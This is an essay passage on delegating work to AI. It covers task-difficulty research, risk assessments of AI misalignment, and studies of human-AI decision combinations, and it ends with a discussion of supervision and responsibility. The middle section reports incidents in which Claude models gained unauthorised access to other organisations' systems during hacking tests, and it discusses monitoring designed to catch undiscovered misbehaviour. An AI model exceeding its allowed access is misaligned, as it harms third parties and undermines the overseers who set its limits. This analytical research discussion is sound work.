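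METR rated tasks for "messiness" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 features of real work that tend to make it harder, such as limited resources, an environment that changes while the agent works, and mistakes it cannot undo. Several of these features correspond to a lack of repetition or feedback. For example, an agent that has sent a customer the wrong contract cannot reset and try again, as it often could with a program, so it does not get many chances to learn what works.

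Agents did worst on tasks that were both long and messy. How much messiness itself contributed is unclear, because messy tasks tended to be longer and very few were short. METR had also chosen the messiness features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, which would exaggerate the effect and make it a poor guide to later models. The trend over time is more informative. Agents improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so METR found no sign that progress was confined to the cleaner ones. But even the messier tasks had at most half of the 16 messiness features, and they were still scored automatically.

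*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the trend from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes are not much easier for AI than those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so moving from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger achievement than moving from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This result is a reason to be careful about extending the trend from short tasks to projects that last for months, though the paper did not study messiness.

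### Rare harms without a series of outcomes

Assessing the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe is close to the opposite extreme from checking a proof by computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly assesses this risk. One concern is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as a series of claims. One is that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely", and others use phrases such as "somewhat likely".

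These phrases express probabilities, but there is no practical way to score them. The chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe is 82 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 36 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Twenty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the risk would not stay constant for 20 years.

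Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, and a year without a catastrophe will not show whether the safeguards would have worked.

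The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. The evaluators had far more information than most outsiders, but no record of similar cases to help them weigh it.

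Less serious incidents provide a few cases to learn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, flagging 9.2 million for closer examination, and found no other incidents as severe.

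Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from activities other than hacking tests, where an incident of this kind may have been impossible. Anthropic had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test, a rate of about one in 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,500 times the first, almost entirely because it uses a different reference class. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside company, so they were not independent and may be better evidence about one faulty setup than about how often models behave this way.

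A developer can still score parts of the problem. For instance, it could hide 100 examples of bad behaviour among ordinary transcripts and count how many its monitoring system finds. If the system finds 90, that is useful evidence that it can catch those kinds of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch bad behaviour the developer has not imagined, which is the greatest worry.

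### Freelance projects

AI is also getting better at work that has no exact test. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Each project has a brief, the necessary files and the finished work of a human professional. People judge whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

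That is a sixteenfold improvement in little more than a year, on work with no automatic test and few close repeats. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Chance therefore cannot explain the improvement, or the gap between Fable 5.2 and two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21 per cent.

No regression equation could have designed a building or animated an advertisement from records of earlier projects. As in the forecasting tournaments, broad training seems to have made up for the lack of a long series of similar cases. Agents may have carried over skills from tasks with exact tests, such as writing code that produces a drawing. Developers may also have trained them on human ratings of similar work. The scores do not show how much each contributed, which matters for predicting progress because carried-over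 skills could help agents improve even in fields where nobody collects ratings.

The index also meets the four conditions better than much freelance work does. The brief is complete at the start, and the client cannot change it halfway through. Each project has a finished example for comparison, which someone commissioning new work would not have. The projects differ greatly, but the same question applies to all of them, so their results form a series, as forecasts of unrelated political events do.

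Scoring such work depends on people who can judge whether it is good enough, and their agreement becomes more important as agents improve. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would still agree 95 per cent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 per cent, random judges would agree only 52 per cent of the time. High agreement was therefore almost guaranteed when the agents were bad, but now it would be evidence that the judges share a standard.

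## The argument from prediction studies to less human judgment over AI

The prediction studies can seem to show that people should have less say over work they delegate to AI. One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. In the tasks researchers studied, formulas matched or beat experts.
2. Experts who adjusted a formula's forecasts usually made them less accurate.
3. Advanced AI is to delegated work what formulas were to those tasks.
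4. The purpose of involving people in such work is to make it more accurate, as measured by some criterion.
5. Human involvement in delegated work should therefore shrink as AI improves.

Several writers defend parts of this argument. In *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson call the evidence for algorithms over experts "overwhelming" and conclude that many decisions "should be turned over to algorithms", with people sometimes staying on to provide commonsense checks. Collins quotes this passage in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*. Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, extends the conclusion from simple formulas to AI, arguing that AI allows better and more consistent decisions than people can make alone and citing graduate admissions as one example.

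These arguments concern forecasts and choices between set options, where the pooled comparisons support them well. Extending them to open-ended work requires a much broader claim, such as that all decisions are actuarial and only the formula is left to find. Recht attributes this view to the technology industry and half of academia, without accepting it.

### When people adjust the answer

The evidence that experts do harm by adjusting a formula's forecasts is weaker than the evidence that formulas predict well. Counsellors in Melton's study made an equation's forecasts slightly worse, but the difference was of borderline significance. According to Scientific American, Kuncel and colleagues' pooled study of hiring and admissions found that hard data alone predicted job performance 50 per cent better than data combined with expert judgment. But that study mainly compared two ways of combining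 information, and did not test experts who started from a formula's forecast and then changed it.

Experiments with AI test this more directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

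Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination would beat the better solo performer about 44 per cent of the time. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the one that scored higher was probably also luckier.

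The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are unrelated |
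|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows what someone could achieve by always knowing whether to trust the person or the AI. Participants came close to this with the birds but not with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, people will find it harder to improve on AI as it overtakes them.

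Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the condition for a useful human contribution into a formula. Suppose the final decision is always either the person's answer or the AI's, and call it an override when the person's answer prevails over a different one from the AI. Then

accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a wrong override.

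A person therefore improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are correct. An organisation can apply the same test to experts who claim to have found a broken-leg case.

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries from scans, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. They overrode the AI 440 times, correctly in 202 cases and wrongly in 238, a net loss of 36 correct answers out of 1,548. They lost a net ten more by abandoning answers on which they and the AI had agreed. The radiologists were right 77 per cent of the time with the AI's help, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone.

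The combination beat both the doctors and the AI in three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their figures suggest that doctors deferred to the AI too little. Radiologists who were wrong at first kept their answer 84 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and was right. Those who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer only 9 per cent of the time. In each of the four studies where the AI was stronger, doctors lost far more correct answers by sticking to their own view than by giving it up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not help on average because radiologists gave them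 too little weight.

### Newer systems and feedback

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and the overall loss may already have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

The pattern persists in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the relevant experiments, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is much less secure, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the gap shrinks to −0.20 when the most unusual experiments are left out. The researchers checked the agents' work on only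 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2024 results. They reviewed the 74 papers behind those results and found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten of the papers told people which answers were right.

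Combinations tended to do better with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). An explanation may make an AI more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out how the cases turn out. However, the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally.

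Berger and colleagues are probably right that short experiments without feedback underestimate what people can learn, but this doesn't necessarily favour more human judgment. In three studies for which they had data on every trial, participants learned to go along with a better AI when they had useful information about it. Part of what people learn from feedback may therefore be to override the AI less. Much open-ended work also resembles the experiments without feedback, because nobody quickly learns whether a decision was right.

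### Whether a language model is actuarial

All of this concerns AI that answers a set question. The claim that AI is to delegated work what formulas were to prediction needs more support. One way to support it would be to show that an AI system is a kind of formula.

A language model runs automatically, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl's definition of an actuarial method also requires empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. The definition excludes a program that only automates clinical judgment, such as one that prints "dependency traits" after a certain test response because clinicians would draw that conclusion.

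Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which includes many human judgments and far fewer records of how those judgments turned out. At this stage it resembles a model of the judge, except that it draws on millions of judges. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it may leave out some of the errors of individual judges but keep the misconceptions that many people share.

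Recht nevertheless argues that today's AI is actuarial because it makes decisions from the rates of past occurrences. But a model can be actuarial for the outcome its developers trained it on without being actuarial for the outcome its user wants. Training on text establishes how often one word follows others, and training on programming problems with automatic tests establishes which code tends to pass. Neither establishes whether a particular plan for a magazine will stop its subscribers from leaving.

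A user with enough records can measure how a model's estimates relate to outcomes for a particular question. A bank could ask a language model to estimate the risk of default on 2,000 recent loans, compare the estimates with the actual defaults, and work out a correction. The model's estimate would then be a cue with a known relation to default, much like a pathologist's rating of a slide in Einhorn's equation. The bank would have to repeat this whenever the developer replaced the model. The publisher could not do the same for its plan because it lacks 2,000 earlier plans with known results.

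The definition of "actuarial" determines whether the record of statistical formulas counts as evidence for an AI system. A system that falls outside the definition has to be judged on its own results. Such a system can still work well, as language models have in forecasting tournaments.

### The consistency of language models

Formulas also beat experts in some studies because they were perfectly consistent. Sarbin's clerk would have got the same forecast from the same two numbers every time, regardless of how the student's file was worded.

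*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are consistent on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

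The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86 per cent of the groups. If mistakes were unrelated, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time (.97¹⁶). The mistakes must therefore have clustered on certain questions, mostly questions about images, which accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across all the models. Taking a model's most common answer over several tries would remove occasional slips, but it would not help with questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

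Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures overstate how often models make mistakes on easy questions in general. The human testers answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of the four testers got wrong. Nobody gave a person all 16 tries, so the 86 per cent has no human equivalent.

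Language models are therefore less consistent than a formula but may well be more consistent than people. Their inconsistency weakens the comparison with formulas only a little, because inconsistency was a small part of what limited the accuracy of Goldberg's clinicians. It could matter more in long jobs. An agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete only 37 per cent of 100-step jobs without a mistake, if its mistakes were independent and it never corrected them.

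### The limit Meehl set on formulas

Meehl thought his results covered only part of a clinician's work. In his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he concluded that clinicians would mostly have to use their heads, because there was no formula for most of their questions. One reason he gave was that many of these questions are open-ended.

A clinic can use a formula to predict whether a patient is likely to respond to a treatment because somebody has already decided what to predict and which answers are possible. A therapist who wonders what a patient's dream means, or what to say next, has to come up with the possible answers first, and a formula can only weigh answers that someone has supplied.

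A language model can propose options that nobody gave it. Asked how to keep subscribers, it will suggest a dozen remedies, and it can then carry out some of them. Meehl's reason for keeping open-ended questions away from formulas therefore doesn't apply to AI. But the studies that favored formulas don't cover AI used this way, since no formula in them had to generate the options.

The nearest evidence comes from the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which separated decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text or an image. People and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), but better in creation tasks (*g* = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of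 task was statistically significant.

They suggest that creative work divides more naturally. A person may supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the background, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two. Their 2026 analysis gives this some support, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

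These results are a reason not to assume that human involvement harms open-ended work as much as it harms choices between set answers. They are only weak evidence that it helps, especially now that AI systems can produce much better work than those in the 2024 analysis.

### Overseers without feedback

Advocates of less human involvement have a good reply to the claim that people should stay in charge where the studies do not apply.

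Suppose a company asks an AI system for a five-year strategy and a director reviews it. Strategy work barely meets any of the four conditions that favoured formulas, so there is good reason to doubt that their success in predicting grades or parole violations is much evidence for trusting the AI's strategy. There is equally good reason to doubt the director's judgment, however sure the director feels, because the director has not had the regular environment, long practice and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition. Tetlock's political experts worked under similar conditions, and simple extrapolation did at least as well as they did. The absence of the conditions that favour formulas therefore weakens the case for relying on the AI without strengthening the case for relying on the director.

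This reply is correct, and it rules out a common defence of human judgment. But the original argument still lacks the positive evidence it needed that people make delegated work worse. Other kinds of evidence may also matter. The director may know something the AI was never told, such as that the company's largest customer is about to be sold. The AI may have an excellent record on smaller tasks whose results somebody could check.

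An overseer also only has to tell good work from bad, which is often easier than doing the work better than the AI. Suppose an AI agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good and gain £10,000 each, and 20 are bad and lose £20,000 each. The table compares four ways of handling them.

| Policy | Good proposals that go ahead | Bad proposals that go ahead | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 80 | 20 | £400,000 |
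| Reject a tenth at random | 72 | 18 | £360,000 |
| Reject half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones | 72 | 10 | £520,000 |
| Approve everything, but limit any loss to £5,000 | 80 | 20 | £700,000 |

The reviewer in the third row is useful even though eight of their 18 rejections are wrong. The reviewer in the second row has no skill and is only a hindrance. Larger losses would not make that reviewer worth having. If each bad proposal lost £50,000, approving everything would lose £200,000 and rejecting a tenth at random would lose £180,000, but rejecting everything would lose nothing. Reviewing proposals one at a time is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones.

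The policy in the last row requires no such skill. Somebody has to set the limit, perhaps by having the agent try each proposal on a few customers first, but can do so without predicting which proposals will fail. The example assumes that the limit does not reduce the gains from good proposals, which would not always be true. Still, people can use methods of controlling delegated work that don't require them to predict better than the AI, and contests between experts and formulas did not test those methods.

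Kahneman and Klein recommend another method that doesn't require a record of outcomes. In a "premortem", the members of a team imagine that their plan has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The idea is that people think of more criticisms when they take failure as certain. A team could do this with an AI's plan as easily as with its own, although a longer list of criticisms isn't necessarily more accurate.

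### Supervision and automation bias

Kahneman and Klein were enthusiastic about replacing loan officers with algorithms, but they agreed that algorithms that replace human judgment "must remain under human supervision". They wanted people to keep monitoring how well an algorithm performs and whether its environment has changed in relevant ways.

Supervising a formula is different from overriding its individual decisions. A bank can forbid its staff to change the formula's decision on any particular loan and still have someone compare forecast defaults with actual ones every month. That person needs the authority to suspend the formula, but does not need to be able to predict defaults better than the formula. Someone can therefore accept that adjusting individual forecasts usually does harm and still want people to supervise the system as a whole.

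Kahneman and Klein also warn that adequate supervision is hard to maintain. They cite research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick from 1999 and 2000 on "automation bias", in which people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. If anything, the doctors in Campagner's studies overrode the AI too often. But they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which would have kept them involved and perhaps made them reluctant to change their minds. Someone who spends months watching an agent work does not have this step to keep them involved.

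Better AI could make this problem worse. A reviewer who checks 200 actions a day will encounter about one mistake a day if the agent gets one action in 200 wrong, but only about one every five working days if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. The reviewer then has less practice at recognising mistakes and less reason to expect one. Recht fears that, over the longer term, professionals will defer to software so much that they lose their expertise. A doctor who has stopped diagnosing patients may no longer be able to tell when the software is failing.

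Organisations can counter this to some extent by planting mistakes. Airport security software, for example, adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners whether they spotted them. This measures how vigilant the screeners are and gives them some rapid feedback. Planting mistakes works less well for open-ended tasks, where the most serious mistake may be one that nobody thought to plant.

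### Goals and responsibility

For some tasks, accuracy is nearly all that matters. If a bank wants to know which borrowers will default, letting a loan officer change the formula's forecasts just to keep a person involved will probably lead to worse loans.

But people also decide what the work is for. An AI agent might correctly predict that a magazine will keep more subscribers if the cancel button is hard to find. Someone still has to decide whether the magazine should treat its readers that way, and a better forecast of cancellations would not settle that. The agent may have a sensible view, and the publisher may want to hear it, but the prediction studies are not evidence about whose view should prevail.

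Even in medicine, where decisions depend heavily on prediction, greater accuracy does not automatically justify giving statistical methods authority over doctors. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) accepts that statistical predictions of illness have consistently been more accurate than doctors' predictions from the same facts. It argues that this is not enough to justify making doctors follow clinical guidelines, because the research compared risk assessments, not the decisions that doctors and guidelines would lead to. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that an average score leaves out. This is a fair reason to be cautious about removing their discretion, though some may use that discretion in ways that patients and defendants would not welcome.

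An organisation also can't settle who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes by finding out who would have been best at predicting them. If an agent sends a customer the wrong contract, someone has to put it right, pay for any loss and answer the complaint. Having a manager approve 1,000 of the agent's actions a day doesn't help much, because the manager could take the blame for a mistake but would have had no time to prevent it. To be responsible in a more useful sense, the manager would need the power to change what the agent is allowed to do, and enough information about its results to know when to use that power.
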